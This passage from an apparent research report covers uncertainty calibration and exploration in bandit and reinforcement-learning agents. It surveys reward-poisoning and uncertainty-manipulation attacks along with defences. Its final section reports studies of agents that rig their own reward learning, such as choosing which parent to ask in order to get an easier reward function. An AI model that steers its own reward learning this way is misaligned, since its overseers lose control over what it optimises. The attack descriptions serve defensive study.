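The correlation also ignores scale. Multiplying every standard deviation by 0.3 leaves it unchanged, although the agent would explore far less. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, for example, ensembles disagreed less as their networks got wider, yet those trained on handwritten digits became slightly better at using their uncertainty to tell digits from unfamiliar pictures of clothing. A builder who looked only at how well uncertainty separated digits from clothing would have preferred the widest networks, even though their uncertainty had shrunk the most.

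### Shrinkage and distance from the data

The next test is to retrain the model on increasingly large samples and record its uncertainty at the same inputs each time. For a well-sampled arm, the standard deviation should halve whenever the amount of data quadruples. The number of training steps should stay fixed, because otherwise noise that shrinks with more training steps, regardless of the data, could pass the test.

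Some common networks fail even the weaker requirement that more data should mean less uncertainty. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on samples of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Uncertainty rose as they added training images up to about 1,000, and fell only after that. With the smallest samples, the ensembles were about as uncertain about the images they classified correctly as about those they got wrong.

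In experiments with simpler networks, uncertainty was lowest in large models trained on little data, where researchers had expected it to be highest. An exploring agent with a large network also starts with little data. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same images.

Fellaji and Pennerath also tested the CIFAR-10 networks far from their training data, using photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Large networks trained on little data were less uncertain about the house numbers than about ordinary test images. So were small networks trained on a lot of data, a result Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. In both cases, using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images worked worse than guessing. The results show that builders of reward models have to check for this failure, but not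 how often it would occur in a well-designed one, because these networks were classifiers without frozen random parts.

A model can pass either test and still be miscalibrated. A standard deviation that is always 0.3 times the right size still shrinks at the right rate. The builder chooses the distant inputs, and these may be easier to recognize as unfamiliar than anything the agent will meet. For example, an image of a house number looks nothing like an image of a frog, but an agent's next untried action often differs from a familiar one in a single feature. A harder version of the distant-input test leaves one arm, or one region of the state space, out of the training data and compares the model's ranges with rewards that another policy gathered there.

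### Predicting several outcomes together

Joint predictions, introduced earlier with two coin tosses, test more directly whether a model separates ignorance from randomness. For example, a coin might land either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. One model treats the tosses as independent and fair, while another assigns probability 1/2 to all heads and 1/2 to all tails. Both assign probability 1/2 to the correct result of a single toss. For ten tosses, the first model assigns the correct sequence a probability of 1/1,024, while the second still assigns it 1/2. If the loss is the natural logarithm of one over the probability, both models have a loss of 0.69 on one toss, but on ten tosses the first has a loss of 6.93 and the second 0.69.

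Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, applied this kind of score to problems generated by small random networks, for which they knew the true probabilities and could produce unlimited test data. These are some of their results, where lower is better in the last three columns and calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels |
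|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Weight noise with a prior | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with frozen networks | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score almost the same in the first three columns. Ranking them by calibration error would put the single network first, though it doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty at all, and the ensemble with frozen networks last.

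Osband and colleagues then used the methods for Thompson sampling on bandits with 1,000 actions, leaving out Langevin sampling because it was too slow. Over 50,000 steps, regret was highly correlated with the loss on ten labels but not significantly correlated with the loss on one label.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) illustrates the difference with a bandit that has one unknown action. Suppose 99 actions are known to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while the hundredth gives either always 1 or always 0. Trying the hundredth action once reveals which. But its expected reward is also one half, so an agent that uses only single predictions can't tell it from the others and needs about 50 guesses on average to find it, even if it never repeats one. Jointly predicting the results of two pulls in a row is enough to identify it. The paper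 also found that better joint predictions correlated with better decisions in small tasks with many steps.

The test's usefulness depends on which inputs the builder groups together. If ten inputs are unrelated, the correct joint prediction is the product of the separate predictions, so the test adds nothing to checking each one separately. The groups should include repeated inputs and close neighbors.

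### Rewards the agent chose to collect

All these tests need observed rewards, and an agent collects rewards only from the arms it pulls, so the less it pulls an arm, the less that arm counts in the test. An overconfident agent that pulls arm B on 0.04% of its turns gets an average of 0.4 rewards from B in 1,000 turns, and a held-out tenth of its data will usually contain none. The test will then show good coverage if the agent's range for arm A is right, however wrong its range for B is.

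Even the rewards an agent collects can give a biased estimate of an arm's value. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, the expected value of an arm's observed average is at or below its true mean. An agent tends to stop pulling an arm after early bad luck, so the low average stays, but after good luck it keeps pulling and corrects the estimate. Suppose an arm pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an agent pulls it a second time only if the first payout was 1. The final average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Its expected value is 0.375, although the arm's true mean is 0.5.

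*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the size of this bias for a standard optimistic agent. By its formula, if two equally good arms have payouts with a standard deviation of 1, each arm's average is about 0.12 standard errors too low after 10,000 pulls and still 0.08 too low after 100 million.

Thompson sampling also has a problem when arms are equally good. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) ran it 10,000 times on two identical arms in *Stable Thompson Sampling*. The first arm's share of pulls was close to uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the usual confidence intervals contained the true mean rewards less often than they should have. A builder could therefore see poor coverage even if the agent's posterior was exact.

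Reweighting can correct for the agent's choices if the builder records the probability of each one. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) uses reweighting to construct valid confidence intervals from data gathered by Thompson sampling. The simplest weighting divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. This method fails for an optimistic agent, which gives most actions a probability of zero. It is also very noisy for the overconfident agent above, because a single payout from B would count as about 2,300.

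A more reliable method is to make a few choices at random and check calibration on those. If 2% of pulls go to one of two arms at random, 1,000 pulls include about ten random tries of B. If B's average reward is 0.1 lower than A's, these ten tries lose about one unit of reward in total. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, the tries give an estimate of B's average with a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to reveal a large error. In a task with many steps, though, occasional random actions reach only states near the agent's usual path.

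### What a wrong spread costs

Suppose two arms have estimated averages of 0.6 and 0.5, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.1. A Thompson sampling agent tries the lower arm 16% of the time. The table shows what changes if the agent's spread is too wide or too narrow, with the estimates held fixed:

| Spread the agent uses | Chance of trying the lower arm | Average wait for the first try | Chance with 25 times as much data |
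|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16% | 6 pulls | Almost 0 |
| 4.5 times too wide | 41% | 2 pulls | 13% |
| 0.3 times the right width | 0.04% | 2,300 pulls | Almost 0 |

The wide agent wastes many pulls, but it still gets data from them. Uncertainty shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so the wide agent needs about 20 times as much data (4.5 squared) to behave like the correctly calibrated agent. This holds only if its excess uncertainty also shrinks with more data. Excess uncertainty from payout noise never shrinks, as with the noisy television.

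The narrow agent behaves as if it had 11 times its actual data. If early luck made the worse arm look better than it is, further pulls of that arm correct the mistake. But if bad luck made the better arm look worse, the agent keeps pulling the worse arm, much as a greedy agent does. In *Priors Matter* (2025), van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan make the same distinction for optimistic bounds, which waste trials if they are too loose but can keep an agent from ever trying the best action if they are too tight.

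This damage is easy to miss in a short test. The estimated order of the arms is right 84% of the time, so the narrow agent has the lowest expected loss on the next pull, at 0.008, compared with 0.024 for the correct agent and 0.049 for the wide one. The correct agent's exploration reduces its loss only on later pulls, so a builder who tunes the spread on short runs is likely to make it too narrow.

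### Small errors that never go away

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, tested posteriors that were too wide and too narrow in a simulated two-armed bandit. The arms had mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agents' priors ranked them in the wrong order, with a mean of 0.1 for the better arm and 0.9 for the worse one, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One agent used the exact posterior, another a posterior 4.5 times as wide, and a third a posterior 0.3 times as wide. Over 1,000 runs of 100 pulls, both inexact agents had more regret than the exact one. The agent with the wide posterior explored too much, and the agent with the narrow posterior mostly stayed with the worse arm.

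A rough calculation shows how the narrow agent gets stuck. After enough pulls, its estimate of the worse arm's mean reward settles near 0.5. Its estimate for the untried better arm is still 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of the correct 0.5. It therefore tries the better arm about once in 260 pulls, and in about two runs out of three it would never try that arm. An exact agent with the same data would try it on about one pull in five.

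The errors in this simulation are large, but Phan and colleagues also prove that small ones can be enough to make regret linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of pulls. They measure the error with the α-divergence,

D = [ 1 − ∫ p(m)^α q(m)^(1−α) dm ] / [ α(1 − α) ]

where p is the density of the exact posterior, q is the density of the approximation and m is the list of average payouts. At α = 1 and α = 0, the limits of this formula are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Approximations chosen to make D small tend to cover everything the posterior considers possible if α is large, and to concentrate on its main peak if α is small. Variational inference minimizes the version with α = 0.

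Their first theorem covers every α above 0 and concerns too much exploration. The approximation divides the exact posterior probability that the better arm is better by a number r slightly above 1, and moves the remainder to the opposite order. The agent then picks the worse arm on at least a fraction 1 − 1/r of its pulls, however much data it has. At α = 1, the error is at most ln r. With r = 1.01, the error is therefore no more than 0.01, yet at least about 1% of pulls go to the worse arm. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, the agent loses at least about 0.001 per pull on average. This small loss continues however long the agent runs, so regret grows linearly, even if the agent uses the approximation for only a tenth of its pulls.

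The second theorem concerns too little exploration and covers every α below 1. Here the approximation rules out the better arm being better. If the prior gives the wrong order a probability of 90%, the error at α = 0 is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The prior also treats the worse arm's payout as independent of the gap between the arms, so pulling the worse arm reveals nothing about which is better. The agent pulls the worse arm forever, the probability stays at 90%, and the error stays at about 0.11.

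These theorems show that a small approximation error does not guarantee low regret. Phan and colleagues say explicitly that low regret remains possible with a small error. Their approximations are worst cases, built to favor the wrong arm at every step. In practice, this means that a low training loss for variational inference does not guarantee good exploration.

*Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) analyzes draws from a model that starts with random weights and trains on rewards without added noise. Leaving out the noise makes the spread of the draws too narrow. In the earlier one-arm example, where the prior and the payouts both have variance 1, this method gives a standard deviation of 1/(n + 1) after n payouts instead of 1/√(n + 1). After 99 payouts, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1. The paper concludes that its regret bound still holds if the ratio of the approximate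 density to the exact one stays bounded. But in the one-arm example, the ratio at the peak is √(n + 1), which grows without limit. A bounded ratio is also not enough in general, because the approximation in the second theorem fails even though it never exceeds 1.11 times the exact density.

### Errors that shrink with the data

In *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) respond to Phan and colleagues by making the approximation error shrink over time. They start with an example in which the approximation for the worse arm is exact except for a small chance of a very high draw, which makes the agent pull that arm. If this chance stays at 10%, the agent makes about 1,000 wrong pulls in 10,000. If the chance falls as one over the square root of the number of pulls so far, the agent makes about 200 wrong pulls. If it falls as one over the number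 of pulls, the agent makes about ten, and the total grows only logarithmically.

Their method produces each draw by a short random walk from the previous one:

θ ← θ + h × (slope of the log posterior at θ) + √(2h) × random noise

Here θ is the list of the reward model's parameters and h is the step size, which is inversely proportional to the number of payouts from the arm. The slope moves θ towards likely values, and the noise keeps it from settling on the single most likely one. The posterior changes little from one pull to the next, so a fixed number of steps is enough, and each step needs only a fixed number of stored rewards. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that regret then grows logarithmically, as it does with exact draws.

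The proof requires the log posterior to have a single peak and limited variation in its curvature, but a neural network's posterior usually has many peaks. To get the guarantee, Mazumdar and colleagues also widen the posterior that the agent samples from, multiplying its variance by roughly 8dκ³, where d is the number of parameters and κ, which is at least 1, measures how uneven the curvature is. When d and κ are both 1, this makes the standard deviation about 2.8 times as large. The extra width gives the best arm a reasonable chance of a high draw even after a run of unusually low rewards.

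*Accelerating Approximate Thompson Sampling with Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) adds momentum to the random walk, which reduces the sampling effort from order d to order √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 parameters, that could cut the work by a factor of about 100, but the proof again requires a single peak. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) proves a regret bound for Thompson sampling with nonlinear models trained from random starting weights, so the theory is no longer limited to this kind of random walk.

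### When a narrower posterior works better

With deep networks, the posterior that an algorithm tries to match may itself be wrong. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart and colleagues raised the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. For a bell-shaped posterior, this multiplies the variance by T. A temperature of 0.1 therefore makes the standard deviation 0.32 times as large, close to the narrow spread in the simulation by Phan and colleagues. In theory, T = 1 should be best.

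On small versions of Atari games, agents at temperatures below T = 1 earned more reward, even on the game the researchers had used to tune the agent at T = 1. On the treasure grid, ten networks trained at T = 0, which removes the sampling noise, did better than the full posterior.

This doesn't mean that overconfidence helps exploration, because the ten networks at T = 0 still differed from one another and gave the agent some variation to explore with. The assumptions behind the posterior also appear to have been wrong. The usual prior on network weights is a bell curve, but across 18 tasks the trained weights had more extreme values than a bell curve allows for. The usual model of the errors in value learning is also a bell curve, and statistical tests rejected it in all 19 tasks van der Vaart and colleagues examined. With the wrong error model, a posterior can shrink at the wrong rate even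 with unlimited data.

A builder can compute the posterior very accurately and still get the wrong amount of exploration. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes Thompson sampling with a wrong model as still poorly understood, though its behavior with a correct model is well studied.

### Repairing the estimate

The simplest repair is to rescale the model's uncertainties. The builder divides each held-out error by the model's standard deviation, preferably measuring errors against averages of repeated payouts. The results should have a standard deviation of 1. If it is 3.3 because the model's spread is 0.3 times the right width everywhere, multiplying every uncertainty by 3.3 corrects it. But a single multiplier can't correct a spread that is too wide for familiar actions and too narrow for unfamiliar ones. Nor can it help when an ensemble's members agree completely,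 because their standard deviation is zero and remains zero after rescaling.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* hypothesizes that a wide network already averages many different internal predictions, which hides their disagreement, and tries to recover that disagreement from inside the network. Selecting ten different subsets of one trained network's weights recovered nearly as much disagreement as training ten separate networks. On larger image models, a related method often ranked errors better but had worse calibration. The approach is promising for reward models that are too large to train many times, but the tests above are needed before relying on it for exploration.

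Some agents benefit from a posterior that is deliberately too wide. Halder and colleagues multiply the posterior variance by a factor that grows very slowly with the planned number of pulls. For 10,000 pulls they used about 9.7, which makes the standard deviation 3.1 times as large. In a test with four arms, two of them tied for best, this gave confidence intervals the right coverage at every level from 75% to 99%. The regret bound rises by at most about the same factor. The proof allows no more than two tied best arms. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off for optimism, where doubling the exploration bonus halves the bias in standard errors but roughly quadruples the regret.

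Forced exploration works even when the builder doesn't know how narrow the spread is. At pull t, the agent picks an arm at random with some probability and otherwise acts as usual. The third theorem by Phan and colleagues covers approximations whose error is bounded for some α ≤ 0. Under standard assumptions about priors and payouts, the average regret per pull goes to zero even if the error is large, although the theorem gives no rate. It requires the probability of a random pull to fall to zero, but slowly enough that the total number of random pulls grows without limit. A probability of 1/t qualifies and gives about five random pulls in the first 100 and 14 in the first million. A probability of 1/t² falls too fast, because the expected total stays below two.

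The random pulls work because they give every arm unlimited data in the long run, so the exact posterior settles on the best arm. An approximation with this kind of bounded error must then settle on that arm too.

In simulations, forced exploration reduced regret for the narrow agent and for small ensembles. It also helped variational inference on a bandit with 50 arms, where about 255 of 3,000 pulls, or five per arm, were random. It didn't help the wide agent, which already had enough data. To confirm this, Phan and colleagues let one agent collect data for another. An exact agent did as well with the wide agent's data as with its own, while the narrow agent improved considerably with an exact agent's data. The theorem applies only to bandits, and occasional random moves would not solve the 20-step grid.

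Better priors address the problem at its source when a wrong prior is causing it. Van der Vaart and colleagues replaced the bell-curve prior with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and allows more extreme weights. This change took one line of code and improved returns at T = 1 without further tuning. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on unrelated tasks did better still, and on three games nearly closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0.

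Correcting the error model worked less well. Van der Vaart and colleagues fitted it to the errors of an agent that had already mastered each game, information a new agent wouldn't have. The full posterior then beat T = 0 on every game but one, where the agent learned nothing. But both did much worse than agents with only the better prior, probably because the more realistic error model has a very sharp peak, which makes the network harder to train.

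## When the uncertainty is manipulated

The tests in the previous section assume that the rewards are genuine. If someone alters both an agent's training rewards and the held-out rewards, the agent's predicted ranges will fit the held-out rewards well even though they are centered on the wrong values. Altered inputs can also mislead an agent by making something new look familiar or something familiar look new. An agent that learns its reward function from people may be able to influence what they teach it.

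Experiments show that false rewards can ruin the training of simulated deep reinforcement learning agents. The main experiments with altered inputs used classifiers and regression models instead of agents. The evidence on agents that influence their own reward learning is mostly theoretical, with one experiment in a small grid world.

### False rewards

A confidence interval narrows as the number of rewards grows, whether or not the rewards are genuine. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study a bandit in which most rewards are genuine but an adversary changes some of them. In one example, click fraud, a bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up an ad but never clicks on it, so the ad looks unpopular and a competitor's ad gains. They measure an attack by its total corruption C, the sum over rounds of the largest change to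 any arm's reward.

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm B has a mean reward of 0.5, with all rewards between 0 and 1. An optimistic agent plans 10,000 pulls and gives an arm with n pulls the usual bonus of √(2 ln 10,000 / n). It first pulls each arm 1,000 times, so both bonuses fall to about 0.14. During these pulls, an attacker lowers A's rewards by a total of 200. A's observed average is now 0.4 and its interval runs from 0.26 to 0.54, which excludes the true mean of 0.6.

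The attack then stops, but the agent doesn't recover. B's score is 0.64, and it would stay above A's 0.54 until the agent had pulled B more than 14,000 times. The agent therefore pulls B in all 8,000 remaining rounds and never collects the true rewards from A that would dilute the false ones.

A Thompson sampler has the same problem because the width of its posterior also depends on the number of pulls. If payouts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the posterior standard deviation after 1,000 pulls is about 0.01, and A's true average is about 20 of these posterior standard deviations from the agent's estimate. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Wang and Singh, 2024) points out that an agent can't compute the true posterior if it receives only corrupted rewards. The paper's agents instead draw from distributions that are harder to manipulate. It proves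 that they achieve near-optimal regret under any attack strategy, whether or not the amount of corruption is known in advance.

### Widening the interval

A total corruption of C can move an average over n pulls by at most C/n, so the simplest defense, used by Lykouris and colleagues, is to add C/n to the usual width. In the example, A's interval becomes 0.4 ± 0.34, which includes the true average. The agent goes back to A after about 570 more pulls of B, and A's average then starts to recover.

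The table gives the total regret over the 10,000 rounds, assuming that the averages are exact apart from the corruption:

| Bonus | Regret with honest rewards | Regret with a corruption of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100 | 900 |
| Widened by 200/n | about 230 | about 285 |

The wider interval more than doubles the regret when nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues name this as the drawback of the method, since it adds regret proportional to C even without corruption. The builder also has to guess C, and if the guess is too low, the true average can still fall outside the interval.

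Their better method runs two copies of an algorithm that pulls the arms in rotation and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. The fast copy uses roughly the usual intervals. The slow copy acts in one round out of C, chosen at random, so on average it is exposed to about one unit of corruption in total. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. With C = 200, the slow copy gets about 50 of the 10,000 rounds, so it takes a long time to correct the fast one, but regret with uncorrupted rewards stays close to normal. When C is unknown, the agent runs about log T copies over T rounds, each acting half as often as the one before.

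No defense can prevent all losses from corruption. Suppose one arm gives 1 more reward per round than another, and the attacker makes them look identical for the first 200 rounds. The agent can only guess, so it loses about 100 in reward. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted rewards must, under some attacks, lose an amount proportional to C.

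Later algorithms reduced how much the corruption adds to regret. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) compares the original bound, in which C multiplies the ordinary regret, with a 2019 bound in which it is only added. With ten arms, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, and C = 200, the original bound is 180,000 and the newer one about 2,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent can lose at most 100,000 in a million pulls of these arms, so only the newer bound is informative.

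Linear reward models with d features had a similar gap between the proven regret and the lower bound. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) widens the confidence region for the weight vector and proves regret of order Cd√T when C is known. The lower bound is of order d√T + dC, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) credits a 2022 algorithm with matching it up to logarithmic factors. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 200, the first formula gives two million and the second gives 12,000. These guarantees cover linear models and bandits, so they may not hold for a neural network.

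### How little corruption is enough

An attacker who wants the agent to prefer a bad arm can leave that arm's rewards alone and lower the rewards the agent sees from the others. The agent soon all but stops pulling the others, which leaves the attacker little to corrupt. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun and colleagues, 2018) proves that the total corruption in such an attack grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, for ε-greedy and optimistic agents, even if the attacker doesn't know the arms' average rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total for optimistic agents to the order of √(log T) and proves that it can't go much lower. Increasing T from ten thousand to a hundred million raises √(log T) by only 41%.

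*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that a learner's efficiency makes it more vulnerable to attack, because an agent that quickly gives up on poor actions also quickly gives up on actions that only appear poor. The paper considers an attacker who faces a series of agents and starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. The attacker can learn what it needs from the early agents' exploration, and the final attack cost is provably not much higher than for an attacker who knew everything from the start.

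Small changes to rewards can add up over many steps. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show that changing each reward by at most Δ can shift learned values by up to Δ/(1 − γ), or ten times Δ if the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose the best action in every state is worth exactly 1 more than each alternative. With γ = 0.9, the agent eventually learns the best policy if Δ is below 0.05, because the attack can then shift each action's value by less than 0.5, which is too little to change which action is best. If Δ is above 0.95, the attacker can impose any policy. The theorems don't establish what happens between these two values.

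This suggests designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. But the result covers an ε-greedy agent that stores a separate value for every state and action, and the guarantee doesn't bound how long the agent takes to recover.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022). They attacked six deep learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC, on eight simulated control tasks. The attacker knew neither the algorithm nor how the environment worked, and corrupted between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. They repeated each experiment ten times and recorded the best policy the agent learned at any point, which is a strict test of an attack.

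Changing rewards at random moments usually did little harm. If all episodes have the same length, such changes lower every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Attacks that changed the rewards for particular actions usually led to much worse policies, although they failed in a few cases, such as a Dueling agent learning to land a spacecraft. The results show that false rewards can mislead deep agents, but none of these agents used epistemic uncertainty to explore. The argument that uncertainty-driven exploration makes misleading an agent easier therefore still depends on the bandit theorems.

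Uncertainty itself might help detect false rewards. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Its method, TRACER, gives less weight in training to data with more uncertain value estimates, on the assumption that corrupted data tend to produce such estimates. TRACER outperformed several earlier methods when states, actions, rewards or all of them contained errors.

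The assumption is weakest when the attack is consistent. If the attacker in the two-arm example lowers all of A's rewards by 0.2, the rewards vary no more than before, so nothing looks suspicious. Exploration adds another difficulty, because the first uncorrupted rewards from a new region also come with high uncertainty, and the agent most needs to learn from those.

### Inputs that look too familiar or too new

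An attacker can also change the model's inputs instead of the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which lower the model's uncertainty, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it, and neither has to change the prediction.

In the linear reward model from earlier, the agent has tried only the action with features (1, 0), and its prediction for that action has a standard deviation of 0.1. If someone changes the second feature from 0 to 0.6, the predicted reward stays the same because the estimate of the second weight is still 0, but the standard deviation rises to 0.61. An agent with a bonus of one standard deviation would then rate the action much higher. Manipulation can also hide uncertainty. An untried action with features (1, 1) has a standard deviation of about 1, but if a faulty or hijacked sensor reports its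 second feature as 0, the standard deviation drops to 0.1 and the action loses nearly all of its bonus.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, demonstrated the effect on large image classifiers. Their attack makes tiny changes to images so that the model becomes less confident where it is right and more confident where it is wrong, while every predicted label stays the same. They then measured the error rate among the model's most confident predictions, averaged over every possible cutoff. The attacker worked out the changes on other models, without access to the target's internals. The columns give the maximum change to a pixel as a share of the full brightness range:

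| Model under attack | Accuracy throughout | Error, no attack | Error, 0.05% | Error, 0.5% | Error, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNet | 77.7% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| Five ResNet50s, attacker uses other designs | 77.6% | 6.4% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| Five ResNet50s, attacker uses the same design | 77.6% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 38.1% |

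If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error would be between 22% and 24% for these models. Several entries are well above that, so a user who trusted the confident predictions would do worse than one who picked predictions at random. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Larger ensembles were more resistant, but even the ensemble of five's uncertainty estimates lost most of their value. The attacker also needed to know the correct labels or guess them well, which limits large-scale attacks.

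For this report, that study's main weakness is that it measured the ensemble's average confidence, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, rather than the disagreement between members, which an exploring agent would use. This is typical of the field. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that, apart from earlier work by the same authors, the leading studies relied only on estimates of aleatoric uncertainty.

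In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attack regression models, which are closer to a reward model because they predict a number with a posterior. With a linear model trained on only ten points, most of the successful changes moved the input away from the training data, where the posterior is wider. Small changes to an input in the middle of the data could not produce the target variance. They expected little effect with a thousand points, since almost all the remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric, which changing the input cannot affect. An agent is therefore most exposed early on, when it relies most on its uncertainty.

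In one test, a small Bayesian neural network rated wines from 11 chemical measurements. Altering the measurements raised both the predicted quality and its variance. For one wine, the predicted probability of a score above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. Changes computed for one network design shifted the average prediction of another almost as effectively, so keeping the design secret offers little protection.

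Arce and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, which should make it more uncertain. Raising its uncertainty on digits was easier than lowering it on letters, though a strong enough attack of either kind nearly erased the difference in uncertainty between the two. The network had only two layers of ten neurons, so these results may not hold for larger networks.

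Even attacks aimed only at accuracy can distort uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applied three standard attacks to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On most of 16 datasets, the attacks lowered both the model's accuracy and its estimated uncertainty.

The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many versions on image classifiers and found that several made the models harder to fool but worse at ranking their own errors. In the paper's alternative, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Each class's share of the evidence is its probability, and the total indicates how much the model knows. Training penalizes changes in the logarithms of these amounts under attack. If no logarithm moves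 by more than 0.1, the total changes by at most 11% and each probability by at most 22%. The method improved accuracy under attack and the ranking of errors.

It's less clear that this would suit an exploring agent, because a model trained to ignore small differences could treat an untried action as familiar if it closely resembles one the agent has tried.

An attack's effect on an agent also depends on whether it raises or lowers the agent's uncertainty, and a test on fixed images can't show this difference. As with ordinary miscalibration, too much uncertainty leads the agent to data that correct it, unless the attacker keeps supplying new inputs, while too little keeps the agent away from those data. Lowering uncertainty, which Arce and colleagues found harder, is therefore more dangerous for exploration.

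### Agents that influence what they learn

The last kind of manipulation needs no attacker. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns its reward function while trying to earn as much reward as possible. If the agent's actions affect what it learns, the agent may steer the learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

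In one example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it will ask the mother to get the higher reward. The child learns nothing from her answer, because it chose its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

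Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. The agent may rig the process even when doing so lowers its reward under every possible reward function. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions merely reveal those facts. In symbols, for a reward function R, a history h of actions and observations, and possible environments μ,

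P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

with the sum over all environments. The agent's choices affect how much it finds out about μ, but they have no effect on which R belongs to each μ. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they think, because asking either one then reveals the same fact.

Ordinary Bayesian learning about a fixed fact has this property. The agent's forecast of heads for the untossed coin described earlier is 50%. One toss moves this forecast to 67% or 33% with equal probability, so the agent can't expect a toss to move its forecast in a direction it prefers.

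An agent can manipulate a learning process even when its actions leave the expected reward function unchanged, so this weaker condition isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

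Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with Q-learning, a standard value-learning algorithm, in a grid of 12 cells with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step cost 0.1. They compared the ordinary agent with one for which the mother's answer always defined the right career, whether or not it asked her. Both agents knew how likely each combination of answers was:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's behavior | Reward it counted | True reward | Other agent's reward |
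|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

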